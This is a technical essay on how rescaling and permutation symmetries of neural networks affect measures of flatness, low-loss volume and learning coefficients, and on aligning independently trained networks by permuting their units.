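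Where the output metric exists, flatness measured with it does not distinguish between exact solutions under squared loss. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian at any solution that fits every example equals the metric, so the curvature is 1 in every direction, as in the first row of the table. Flatness can differ only away from exact fits or with other losses.

For their experiments, Dong and Cheng replace the ReLU with a square, so that the network computes

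$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,(w_i^{\mathsf T}x)^2=x^{\mathsf T}Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_i a_i\,w_iw_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ and dividing $a_i$ by $c^2$ leaves the function unchanged, so this network has a rescaling symmetry similar to that of ReLU networks. The matrix $Q$ determines the function, so it is a convenient coordinate for the quotient.

They trained such a network to almost zero error, made several copies by permuting and rescaling its units, and compared the Hessian's eigenvalues. In weight space, permutation left the spectrum almost unchanged, while rescaling visibly altered it, especially among the small eigenvalues that people read as flat directions. The effect of rescaling confirms the objection of Dinh and colleagues in a trained network. The spectrum measured in the entries of $Q$ was numerically identical for all copies, which follows from the construction because the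 copies share the same $Q$ and the loss depends only on $Q$.

The quotient in this experiment is also coarser than the one in the paper's theory. A network with two units and two inputs has six weights, and removing two scales leaves four dimensions, but a symmetric $2\times2$ matrix has only three independent entries. The extra dimension comes from mixing the two units in ways that preserve $Q$. Counting by $Q therefore treats all networks that compute the same function as one, while the theory divides out only permutations and rescalings and requires that there be no other redundancy nearby. Quadratic networks with two or more units never meet that requirement.

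Dong and Cheng also report that the weight-space spectrum becomes invariant once they project out the directions along the orbit. I doubt this holds in general. In the scalar ReLU unit, the direction along the orbit already has zero curvature, and after removing it the remaining eigenvalue is still 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$. In their theory, Dong and Cheng themselves warn that restricting the ordinary Hessian to directions across the orbit doesn't generally give the curvature of the quotient.

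Another experiment, with logistic loss, compared curvature with how fast gradient descent reduced the loss over a short run. The overall magnitude of the curvature in $Q$ predicted this speed better than the condition number in weight space, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. These two predictors differ in both the space and the kind of summary, so the comparison doesn't show that the quotient is responsible for the better prediction. Copies with the same $Q$ trained at nearly the same speed, but the rescalings in this test were mild. In the scalar unit, rescaling by 1.1 raises $u^2+v^2$ only from 2 to about 2.04, while rescaling by 10 raises it to about 100.

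## How much of the measured size is symmetry

In the scalar unit, one of the two dimensions of weight space is a rescaling direction, and in the network $\theta$ two of the six are. The proportion is far smaller in larger networks, because a unit with hundreds of weights still has only one rescaling direction. We therefore need to look at networks of realistic size to judge how much of a low-loss set comes from symmetry.

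### Dimensions of a digit classifier

Take a fully connected ReLU network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs, a typical size for classifying small images of handwritten digits. Including biases, it has

$$785\cdot512+513\cdot512+513\cdot10=669{,}706$$

parameters. Its 1,024 hidden units give 1,024 rescaling directions, or 0.15% of the dimensions. A network whose units all differ has $(512!)^2\approx10^{2333}$ permuted copies. (These counts, and the others below that name no source, are plain arithmetic from the layer sizes and not published results.)

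*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) derives the dimension of the zero-loss set. Each output the network must produce on a training example gives one equation in the weights, and an equation usually removes one dimension. Cooper proved that for a network with a smooth activation, $D$ parameters and $K<D$ such equations, the set of weight vectors with zero squared loss is generically a smooth surface of dimension $D-K$, unless it is empty. "Generically" means that the result may require an arbitrarily small change to the desired outputs. The proof uses Sard's theorem, by which almost every choice of desired outputs avoids the exceptional cases.

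With 1,000 training images and 10 outputs, $K$ is 10,000, so the zero-loss set of the digit classifier has 659,706 dimensions. Rescaling accounts for 1,024 of these dimensions, or 0.16%. Dividing out the rescalings reduces the zero-loss set to 658,682 dimensions and the whole parameter space to 668,682, so the difference between them remains 10,000.

ReLU isn't smooth, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this network. But weight space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region every unit is on or off for the same training images. The training outputs therefore depend smoothly on the weights inside each region, so the same argument applies there. This argument doesn't show that the set is nonempty. Cooper guarantees an exact solution only when the activation is suitable and the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. Here that layer has 512 units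 for 1,000 examples. In a later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects exact solutions to exist even when the last hidden layer is much narrower than the guarantee requires.

Cooper also shows that the Hessian at a typical zero-loss point has one positive eigenvalue for each equation, and that the rest are zero. For the digit classifier, that means 10,000 positive eigenvalues and 659,706 zeros, and fewer than one in 600 of the zeros comes from rescaling. Large numbers of zeros in the Hessian therefore occur mostly because the data leave the function undetermined.

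### Redundancy and missing data

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues cite Cooper's high-dimensional minima and write that "Symmetry accounts for much of this degeneracy". This is wrong for the digit classifier with 1,000 images, if symmetry means a change to the weights that preserves the function on every input. Dong and Cheng make the safer claim that symmetry is the source of "a large class" of degenerate directions.

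The survey's claim is easier to defend for linear networks, which the survey itself uses as its illustration. If we remove the ReLUs and biases from the digit classifier, we can insert any invertible $512\times512$ matrix and its inverse at each of the two hidden layers without changing the output. The symmetries then have $2\cdot512^2=524{,}288$ dimensions, compared with 1,024 before. The network computes a single $10\times784$ matrix, and the weight vectors that give the same matrix form a set of 660,832 dimensions. Symmetry accounts for 79% of these dimensions. A ReLU between the layers removes nearly all of this freedom because it permits only reordering and positive scaling.

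Symmetry explains much more of the degeneracy if data-dependent symmetries also count, but "symmetry" then includes parameter changes that give different answers on new images.

How much of the zero-loss set is true redundancy also depends on the amount of data. The following figures assume that the equations are independent, that an exact fit exists, and that the network has no hidden symmetries:

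| Training images | Dimension of the zero-loss set | Part supplied by rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 659,706 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 569,706 | 0.18% |
| 60,000 | 69,706 | 1.5% |
| 66,800 | 1,706 | 60% |
| Every possible input | 1,024 | 100% |

Rescaling accounts for a negligible share of the solution set's dimensions until the equations have removed almost all the others. Only 668,682 directions can affect the function, so with 66,869 or more images there are more equations than such directions, and arbitrary labels generically have no exact fit. If another network of the same shape produced the labels, exact fits still exist, but near each one only the symmetric directions preserve the fit.

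The last row of the table is the setting Şimşek and colleagues used to study zero-loss sets. Their loss covers every possible input, so a network reaches zero loss only if it computes the target function exactly. In one experiment, a network of width 4 generated the data, and all 50 networks of width 10 trained on it reached losses below $10^{-16}$. Such networks have six spare units, which makes them reducible and gives them larger equivalence classes. This redundancy accounts for all of their flat directions, though rescaling and permutation alone do not.

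Real images don't give fully independent equations. If a pixel is blank in every training image, the 512 weights leading from it have no effect on the training loss. Two blank pixels therefore add as many free directions as all the digit classifier's rescalings. This freedom comes from the data, because the weights would matter on an image where those pixels weren't blank.

Dead units can also give a trained network's functional equivalence class many more dimensions than its orbit, regardless of the data. If a unit in the second hidden layer is dead, its 513 incoming parameters and 10 outgoing weights are all free to change, and rescaling accounts for only one of these 523 directions. Two such units contribute more redundancy than all the rescalings combined.

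### Measuring the region around one network

Dimension doesn't measure how far the low-loss set extends. Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to estimate the size of a region around a trained network, the anchor. They choose a cost function and a threshold, and include a weight vector if the cost stays below the threshold along the entire straight line from the anchor to it. Such a region is called a star domain. Its local volume is its measure under a uniform or Gaussian distribution. If that distribution is the one used to initialise the network, the local volume is the probability that a random initialisation lands in the region.

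The cost function can be the loss on a dataset or the average KL divergence from the anchor's predictions. Scherlis and Belrose use KL divergence in their experiments. A low KL divergence requires behaviour similar to the anchor's, not just a similar loss, and the divergence is always zero at the anchor, even if training has not reached a minimum. They also expect regions defined by KL divergence to be more compact and to suit straight lines better.

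To estimate the volume, they draw a random direction $u$ and use binary search to find the distance $r(u)$ at which the cost reaches the threshold. With $D$ parameters and uniform measure, the volume is

$$\mathrm{vol}=V_D\;\mathbb E_u\big[r(u)^D\big],$$

where $V_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a Gaussian measure, they integrate the density along each line instead of using $r^D$ alone.

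The average of the samples is an unbiased estimate, but with high probability it is far too small, reportedly by millions of orders of magnitude. In high dimensions, a few very long directions contribute most of the volume, and random directions practically never point along them. For example, an ellipsoid with half its axes of radius 1 and half of radius 100 has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. A random direction mixes long and short axes about equally, so it leaves the ellipsoid about 1.4 from the center, a distance determined almost entirely by the short axes. In 4,810 dimensions, a typical estimate is then too small by about 4,100 orders of magnitude.

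Large overestimates, by contrast, are very unlikely, because by Markov's inequality the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$. The estimate therefore serves as a lower bound, and a method that gives a larger value is almost certainly more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose obtain larger values by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for this in the average. For large networks, they find the flat directions from the squared-gradient records that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps.

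They tested the method on three models:

- A small fully connected network with 4,810 parameters, trained on handwritten digits. Here they compared several ways of choosing directions. Using only the diagonal of the Hessian, or Adam's records, gave much larger estimates than uniform sampling. The full Hessian surprisingly gave almost no improvement.
- A ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding bad performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended up with a smaller local volume.
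- Pythia 31M. Its local volume fell steeply early in training and then continued to decrease smoothly.

In the ConvNeXt comparison, the poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of the training. Its volume became the smaller of the two at around 30,000 steps, when the two networks' losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged. Both networks have the same architecture and therefore the same number of permuted copies, as long as the units within each network differ from one another, so permutation symmetry cannot explain why the poisoned network ends up with the smaller volume.

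### The symmetric part of the Pythia figure

The estimate for Pythia 31M, one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, covers only one of the network's permuted copies.

The number of copies depends on the configuration. Assume six layers, each with 1,024 feedforward units and eight attention heads, and a residual stream of width 256. (The residual stream is the list of numbers that each position in the text passes from layer to layer.) With a vocabulary of about 50,300 tokens and separate input and output tables, this gives 30.5 million parameters, which fits the model's name. The copies come from three places:

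| What we reorder | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| Feedforward units, in each of six layers | $(1024!)^6\approx10^{15{,}838}$ |
| Attention heads, in each of six layers | $(8!)^6\approx10^{28}$ |
| Coordinates of the residual stream, in all layers together | $256!\approx10^{507}$ |

Together, the permutations give about $10^{16{,}373}$ copies. Counting all of them raises the probability from about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ to about one in $10^{359{,}983{,}627}$, which changes the exponent by less than 0.005%. Scherlis and Belrose give the original exponent to only two significant figures, so the rounding error could be about 300 times as large as this correction.

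The exponent may be much too large. Divided among 30.5 million parameters, it comes to about 39 bits each, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store a number. Either the method misses a lot of volume, or training has moved many weights to values that are very improbable at initialisation, or both. But even if the true exponent were ten times smaller, permutations would account for only about 0.05% of it.

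Continuous symmetries are harder to include. Each of the 48 attention heads has a width of 32, and any invertible $32\times32$ matrix can be inserted, along with its inverse, between the head's value and output matrices. This gives $48\times32^2=49{,}152$ directions, or 0.16% of the parameters. The query–key symmetry adds fewer directions than this because Pythia encodes position with rotations.

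A star domain contains only part of these orbits, because orbits curve and straight lines leave them. For the scalar unit with target 1 and tolerance 0.01, the line tangent to the hyperbola at $(1,1)$ is $(1+t,1-t)$. The output along it is $1-t^2$, which leaves the tolerance at $t=0.1$. Slightly tilted lines get further, but none reaches a solution with $u$ below about 0.78 or above about 1.27 without first leaving the tolerance. The solutions continue along the hyperbola far beyond this range. Under the standard Gaussian distribution, the region visible from $(1,1)$ contains about a third of the solutions' probability. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it contains only about 3%.

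Such losses multiply across tens of thousands of symmetric directions. But for the missing parts of the value–output orbits to account for even 1% of the Pythia exponent, each of the 49,152 directions would have to contribute a missing factor of about $10^{73}$. The missing factors could be large in a very unbalanced network, since moving the scalar unit from $(10,0.1)$ to $(1,1)$ raises the Gaussian density by a factor of $2\times10^{21}$. I think a large contribution is unlikely, because nearly all the directions would have to be more unbalanced than that. Ruling it out would require comparing the sizes of the trained matrices with the initialisation distribution.

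### The learning coefficient

Absolute volume depends on the threshold. A related measure describes how fast the volume shrinks as we lower the threshold. Near a minimum, let $V(c)$ be the volume of the weight vectors whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $c$. For small $c$,

$$V(c)\approx C\,c^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an additional power of $-\log c$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. Halving an already small threshold makes the region about $2^\lambda$ times smaller, so specifying a point in it takes about $\lambda$ more bits.

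If the loss curves upwards in all $D$ directions like a bowl, the region is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to $\sqrt c$, and $\lambda=D/2$. Each direction in which the loss doesn't change lowers $\lambda$ by one half. Directions that are flatter than a bowl but not completely flat each lower it by less than one half, or affect it jointly in a way that can't be separated by direction. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, which is zero on two crossing lines, Lau and colleagues give $\lambda=1/4$ at the crossing.

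Dividing out permutations doesn't change the learning coefficient. It divides $V(c)$ by the same number at every small $c$, which changes $C$ and leaves the exponent alone. Rescalings do affect it. Near a typical point, we can choose coordinates so that $g$ of them run along the orbit and $D-g$ run across it. The loss depends only on the coordinates across the orbit, and near the minimum it rises no faster than some quadratic bowl in those $D-g$ coordinates. The low-loss region therefore contains the bowl's region, and its volume is at least proportional to $c^{(D-g)/2}$. Since a smaller exponent means more volume at small $c$,

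$$\lambda\le\frac{D-g}{2}.$$

The digit classifier has $D/2=334{,}853$. Its 1,024 rescaling directions lower the cap on $\lambda$ by 512, to 334,341. If we measure $\lambda$ with the loss on only 1,000 training images, it falls to 5,000 at a typical zero-loss point, because that loss curves in 10,000 directions. Using so few images lowers $\lambda$ more than 600 times as much as rescaling does.

The cap $\lambda \le d/2$ is sometimes exact, where $d=D-g$ is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) analyses polynomial networks, whose activation raises its input to a fixed power. It assumes noisy observations of the entire function, so finite data leave no additional freedom. Excluding the degenerate functions that smaller architectures produce, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$ if changing the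 weights can change the function in $d$ independent directions at every real parameter vector that computes it. This holds even at some points where the set of functions crosses itself. If the number of independent directions drops to $r<d$ at an interior parameter vector whose units are all in use, $\lambda$ is at most $(d+r)/4$, which is less than $d/2$.

A network with one unit and a squared activation computes $f(x)=b(ax)^2$. We can multiply $a$ by a nonzero constant and divide $b$ by its square without changing $f$. With two parameters and one symmetric direction, the exponent $\lambda$ is at most $1/2$, and it equals $1/2$ for any nonzero function. For the zero function, Graziani's formula gives $\lambda=1/4$, because the loss is proportional to $a^4b^2$ and becomes flatter where $a$ vanishes. At a loss threshold of $10^{-8}$, the exponent $1/2$ gives a volume proportional to $10^{-4}$,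 while $1/4$ gives one proportional to $10^{-2}$. The symmetry is present in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The cap can also be far above the true value. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier upper bound for networks with one hidden layer differs greatly from the known value in some cases, and derives a formula that applies at singular points. Counting symmetric directions gives only the minimum drop in the exponent.

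### What measured learning coefficients add

Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by letting the weights wander randomly near a trained network $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises on average. With $n$ training examples and average loss $L_n$, their estimator is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The random motion favours low loss, and an additional penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ keeps it near the trained weights. In a direction with curvature $h$, a short Gaussian calculation gives a contribution of

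$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

A strongly curved direction contributes almost one half to the estimate, and a flat one contributes nothing. Rescaling directions are flat, so the estimator leaves them out, at least to this order, without our having to list the symmetries.

Lau and colleagues prove that smooth changes of coordinates leave $\lambda$ unchanged, so in theory it is also the same for every rescaled copy. In practice, a strong penalty can make the estimate depend on which copy is used. For the scalar unit with $n=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=100$, the formula gives about 0.37 at $(1,1)$, where the curvature is 2, and about 0.50 at $(10,0.1)$, where the curvature is about 100. The correct value is 0.50 at both points.

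Published estimates for real networks lie below $D/2$, as Scherlis and Belrose point out. Symmetry explains only a small part of the possible range below $D/2$. In Pythia 31M, for instance, $D/2$ is about 15 million, and the value–output symmetries lower the cap by 24,576. Comparisons between training runs give stronger evidence. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates of $\lambda$ and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. The architecture's symmetries were the same in every run, so they can't explain these differences.

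In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters through training. They rounded all the weights to a limited number of values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a larger estimated $\lambda$ needed more values. The relationship was close to linear over selected ranges of training checkpoints, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98. As in the ResNet experiment, $\lambda$ changed while the architecture stayed fixed, so the architecture's built-in symmetries cannot explain the changes.

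The absolute values are less certain than these comparisons. Urdshals and colleagues note that the true learning coefficients of large transformers are unknown, and that the estimates depend on settings such as $\gamma$ and probably differ from the true values. The estimates can show that training changes the effective number of parameters, but I wouldn't use them to calculate the exact fraction of the missing dimensions that is due to symmetry.

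When Scherlis and Belrose varied the threshold $c$ for Pythia 31M, the estimated local volume grew roughly as $c^{D/2}$, as if no direction were flat. This at first looks inconsistent with low learning coefficients. They suspect that it happens because they use KL divergence instead of the training loss, or because the Gaussian distribution limits how far flat directions extend.

A slope of $D/2$ could also come from the sampling method. For a quadratic cost, the distance to the threshold along a fixed line is proportional to $\sqrt c$ unless the line is exactly flat, and a random line almost never is, even if most of the coordinate directions are. Every sampled $r^D$ is then proportional to $c^{D/2}$, and so is their average. For example, if the cost is $x^2$ in a square with coordinates $x$ and $y$, the true region is a strip whose area grows as $\sqrt c$. But if we sample a few random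 lines and the threshold is low enough that they leave the strip before they reach the edge of the square, the estimated area grows as $c$. The same thing happens with a Gaussian measure while the sampled distances are short. A slope of $D/2$ is therefore weak evidence that flat directions are absent.

The constant $C$ also matters at the thresholds people use. At $c=0.01$, the $10^{2333}$ permuted copies of the digit classifier enlarge the volume as much as lowering $\lambda$ by about 1,167 would. This reduction is more than twice the 512 by which rescaling lowers the cap on $\lambda$, but only 0.35% of the cap itself. As $c$ goes to zero, however, any difference in exponent eventually outweighs the copies.

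### Measuring a segment of a connected set

Volume estimates around one network are easiest to interpret when its low-loss region is separate from the others. But a wide network can have a single connected zero-loss set that contains many different functions. One could still define a volume by measuring only a "basin segment", the part of the region where networks compute roughly the same function as the chosen one. Perpendicular to the zero-loss set, the Hessian determines the segment's width. Along the set, we measure how far the weights can move before the network's outputs on a validation set change noticeably. The segment's volume is the product of these two measurements.

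For the digit classifier with 1,000 training images, the Hessian would limit 10,000 directions, leaving the validation set to limit the rest. A validation set of 1,000 images adds only 10,000 equations, so at least 649,706 directions would still have no first-order effect on any measured output. Limiting every direction except the rescalings would take at least 65,869 validation images. With fewer, the segment would still combine networks that behave differently on other images.

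Even unlimited validation data can't constrain the rescaling directions, so the segment is still infinitely long. We therefore have to either divide out the rescalings before measuring, which requires choosing a measure on the quotient, or weight the segment by the initialisation distribution, which makes the answer depend on the initialisation.

### Checks from random sampling and compression

Random sampling avoids the problem of adding up copies, because if we draw complete networks from the initialisation distribution and count those with low loss, the count already includes every permuted and rescaled copy. In the scalar unit with tolerance 0.01, about one draw in 750 has low loss, while only about one in 2,260 lands in the region visible from $(1,1)$. The first rate is the whole low-loss set's share of the initialisation distribution, which is also its push-forward share in the quotient.

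Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Loss landscapes are all you need*, tested a method of this kind called Guess & Check, which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. Scherlis and Belrose report that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those from gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* provides related evidence that SGD finds functions roughly as often as they occur among random networks that fit the data.

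These results support what Chiang and colleagues call the volume hypothesis, that training finds functions that generalise well because they occupy more of weight space. For two regions $A$ and $B$ with low training loss, Scherlis and Belrose write the ratio of the probabilities that training ends in them as

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}\times\frac{\text{average density in }A}{\text{average density in }B},$$

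where $\mu_0$ is the initialisation distribution and the density shows how much more likely training makes a weight vector. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each contain one network and its surroundings. Adding all permuted copies leaves the ratio of volumes unchanged if the units in both networks differ and the copies don't overlap, so permutations can't be the reason why one of two such functions has more volume. Differences in continuous or hidden redundancy still can, and sampling alone doesn't separate these from other differences between the functions.

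Direct sampling works only when success is common enough to observe, so nobody could use it to check the Pythia estimate, whether or not that estimate included the $10^{16{,}373}$ copies.

Compression gives a more practical measure of how much information symmetry makes redundant. If every order of 1,024 units gives the same function, a sender can use the order to encode an unrelated message. The $1024!$ possible orders can encode about 8,769 bits. All the permutations in Pythia 31M together can encode about 54,390 bits, or 6.8 kilobytes. The model takes up about 61 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the saving is 0.011% of its size.

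Continuous symmetries can save more, because each redundant direction frees roughly the bits used to store one number. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He et al., 2024) uses rotations in this way to reduce the storage of language models by 3–5%. A rough count gives a similar figure. A rotation of a residual stream of width $d$ has about $d^2/2$ free directions, and a standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ weights, so a separate rotation for each layer would make about 4% of the weights redundant. The paper's models had been pruned with SliceGPT, which introduces separate rotations. In an ordinary transformer, all layers share one residual stream, so there is at most one such rotation for the whole model. In Pythia 31M, it would have 32,640 free directions, about 0.1% of the parameters.

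## Aligning independently trained networks

Multiplying the share of weight space around one trained network by the number of its permuted copies gives the combined share of those copies, but leaves out every other solution. A second training run from different random weights may end near one of these copies or in an unrelated low-loss region. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by reordering the units of one network to match the other, then measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights.

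### Loss barriers

The two runs use the same architecture and data but different random seeds, so they start from different weights and see the examples in a different order. They end at weight vectors $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ with similar losses. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on the line between them:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)-\lambda L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

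An error barrier is the same quantity computed with the fraction of misclassified examples instead of the loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected.

The two-unit network $\theta=(1,1,2;\;3,-2,-1)$ and its swapped version compute the same function, but there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. At the midpoint, both units are $(2,-0.5,0.5)$. On the training input 2, each unit computes 3.5 and contributes 1.75, so the output is 3.5 instead of 2 and the squared error is 2.25. This is the highest loss on the line, and both ends have zero loss, so the barrier is 2.25. If we swap the units back before drawing the line, the two weight vectors coincide and the barrier disappears.

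A barrier between two unaligned networks is therefore weak evidence that they differ, because their units may be in a different order. There are too many orders to try them all. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and $10^{55{,}109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

### Matching units by their weights

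Weight matching looks for the permutation $\pi$ that brings $\theta_B$ as close as possible to $\theta_A$. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the inner product:

$$\arg\min_\pi\lVert\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2=\arg\max_\pi\;\theta_A\cdot\pi(\theta_B)$$

With one hidden layer, we can score every pair of units, one from each network, by the inner product of their weights. We then need the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the assignment problem, which also describes how to assign workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist for it. Picking the best pair first isn't always optimal. Suppose the scores are:

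| | Unit 1 of B | Unit 2 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | 10 | 9 |
| Unit 2 of A | 9 | 1 |

Taking the 10 first leaves only the 1, for a total of 11. The other pairing gives 18.

Deep networks are harder, because the weights between two hidden layers move when we reorder either layer. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best permutation is then NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is likely to exist. Their method fixes the order of every layer except one. The remaining problem is an ordinary assignment problem with the score matrix

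$$W_\ell^{A}P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^{B})^{\mathsf T}+(W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\mathsf T}P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^{B},$$

where $W_\ell$ contains the weights into layer $\ell$ and $P_\ell$ is the order chosen for that layer in network B. One term compares the units' incoming weights and the other their outgoing weights. The method solves this problem for each layer in turn and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, though not necessarily at the best permutation. It took 3 seconds for the network with three layers of 512 units. In a handful of tests on a network and a randomly scrambled copy, it recovered the exact scrambling.

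A small example from the paper shows why the outgoing weights matter. Two networks have nearly identical units in their first layer, computing $x$ and $(1+\varepsilon)x$. Network A passes only the first unit to the output, and network B only the second. If we match the first layer by incoming weights alone before moving to the next layer, the units keep their order, and the average of the two networks computes about $0.5x$. If we also use the outgoing weights, we swap the units, and the average computes about $x$.

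Repeating the procedure can also improve the averaged network. For two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single pass over the layers gave an averaged network with about 7% accuracy. Repeating the passes until nothing changed raised the accuracy to 51%.

Activation matching instead pairs units that respond similarly to the training examples. A third method from the same paper adjusts the permutation to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave the lowest barriers but required far more computation.

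### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most solutions SGD finds belong to a set whose members can be permuted so that no barriers remain between them. If so, most training runs that look far apart would end in the same low-barrier region or a permuted copy of it.

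Entezari and colleagues had mostly indirect evidence. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between random permutations of a single network and found no statistical difference. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same result would occur if there were many unrelated regions with barriers everywhere. A direct search by simulated annealing took days and lowered the barriers only modestly. Entezari and colleagues did connect networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and proved a version of the claim for wide networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation. Ferbach and colleagues (2023) later proved that SGD solutions for such networks are also linearly connected with high probability.

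Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to reduce the loss barrier to zero between independently trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST. They did the same for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but only after making the networks much wider than usual. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

They also list cases where their methods fail:

- networks that are too narrow;
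- networks early in training;
- VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, on MNIST;
- fully connected networks on MNIST trained by SGD with too low a learning rate, or by Adam with too high a one;
- ConvNeXt, which has few permutation symmetries because many of its filters act on one channel at a time.

Matching fails at some learning rates even though the architecture and its symmetries are the same as in the successful runs. Its success therefore depends on how we train the networks as well as on how many permutations are available.

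Failing to find a good permutation doesn't show that none exists. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for realistically wide networks, since nobody can check all the permutations. Barriers can also come from technical details such as batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's output using stored averages. These averages are usually wrong for the network at the midpoint, and recomputing them can lower the barrier without changing the permutation.

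### Two networks that no permutation connects

In very small networks, we can check every permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks to test whether a point in the square $[-1,1]^2$ has $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. Each network has two hidden layers with two ReLU units each, and an output of at least zero means yes. One network checks $x_2$ in its first hidden layer and $x_1$ in its second, while the other checks them in the opposite order.

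Working through the weights shows that both networks compute

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

everywhere in the square. They agree on every possible training example, but no permutation turns one into the other. There are only four ways to order the units of the second network. In two of them, the midpoint network outputs $-1$ everywhere, so it misses the quarter of the square where the answer is yes. In the other two it computes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which says yes on half of the square instead of a quarter. The midpoint therefore misclassifies 25% of the square in all four cases.

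So a barrier that remains under every permutation doesn't show that two networks behave differently. These two networks differ in which layer performs which part of the computation. This difference resembles the equivalences in deeper networks that permutation and rescaling don't account for.

The conjecture covers only solutions that SGD finds, so the example doesn't contradict it. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that training favours solutions that permutations can connect. Even if the matching experiment succeeded completely, it would therefore provide little evidence about low-loss weight vectors that training never reaches.

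The experiment doesn't measure volume either. We can return to the unit square, with one low-loss disc around $(0.2,0.8)$ and its mirror image around $(0.8,0.2)$. Swapping the units removes the barrier between the centers. If we shrink both radii from 0.05 to 0.005, the discs' share of the square falls by a factor of 100, but the swap still removes the barrier.

### Normalising the units and following geodesics

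Weight matching removes only permutations. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, also remove rescalings. They scale each hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1 and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. They also fix the overall length of the last layer's weights. Fixing that length changes the output scores but not which class scores highest, so they measure barriers in training error rather than loss.

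Each hidden unit's weights now lie on a sphere. Pittorino and colleagues match the units layer by layer, starting from the input, and then follow a geodesic, the shortest path that stays on the spheres. If $a$ and $b$ are the incoming weights of two matched units and $\phi$ is the angle between them, the path is

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,a+\frac{\sin(t\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,b,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

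A straight line passes through the inside of the sphere. For $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, the midpoint of the line is $(0.5,0.5)$, which has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the geodesic is $(0.71,0.71)$, which has length 1. Straight-line interpolation therefore shrinks poorly matched units more than well-matched ones, which changes their relative influence.

They compared three kinds of solution:

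- flatter solutions from replicated SGD, an algorithm designed to find them;
- standard solutions from SGD with momentum;
- deliberately poor solutions, which fit the training data but generalise badly because training started from an adversarial initialisation.

Flatness was measured by multiplying each weight by a random factor close to 1 and recording how much the training error rose. Rescaling a unit doesn't affect this test, because the random factors change the unit's weights by the same percentages whether or not it has been rescaled. Flatter solutions had lower test error.

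The networks were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and VGG16, trained on up to three image datasets. The comparison covered five pairs of networks for each of the six pairings of solution types. Matching the units produced most of the reduction in the barriers. Normalising the units and following geodesics mainly changed the shapes of the paths and the distances between solutions. After both steps, flatter solutions lay closer together than sharper ones, and the error rose more slowly near the flatter end of a path.

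Barriers were lowest between two flat solutions and highest between two poor ones. All three kinds of solution fit the training data, so the poor ones belong to the same low-error set, but even after alignment they did not lie in the same low-barrier region as the others.

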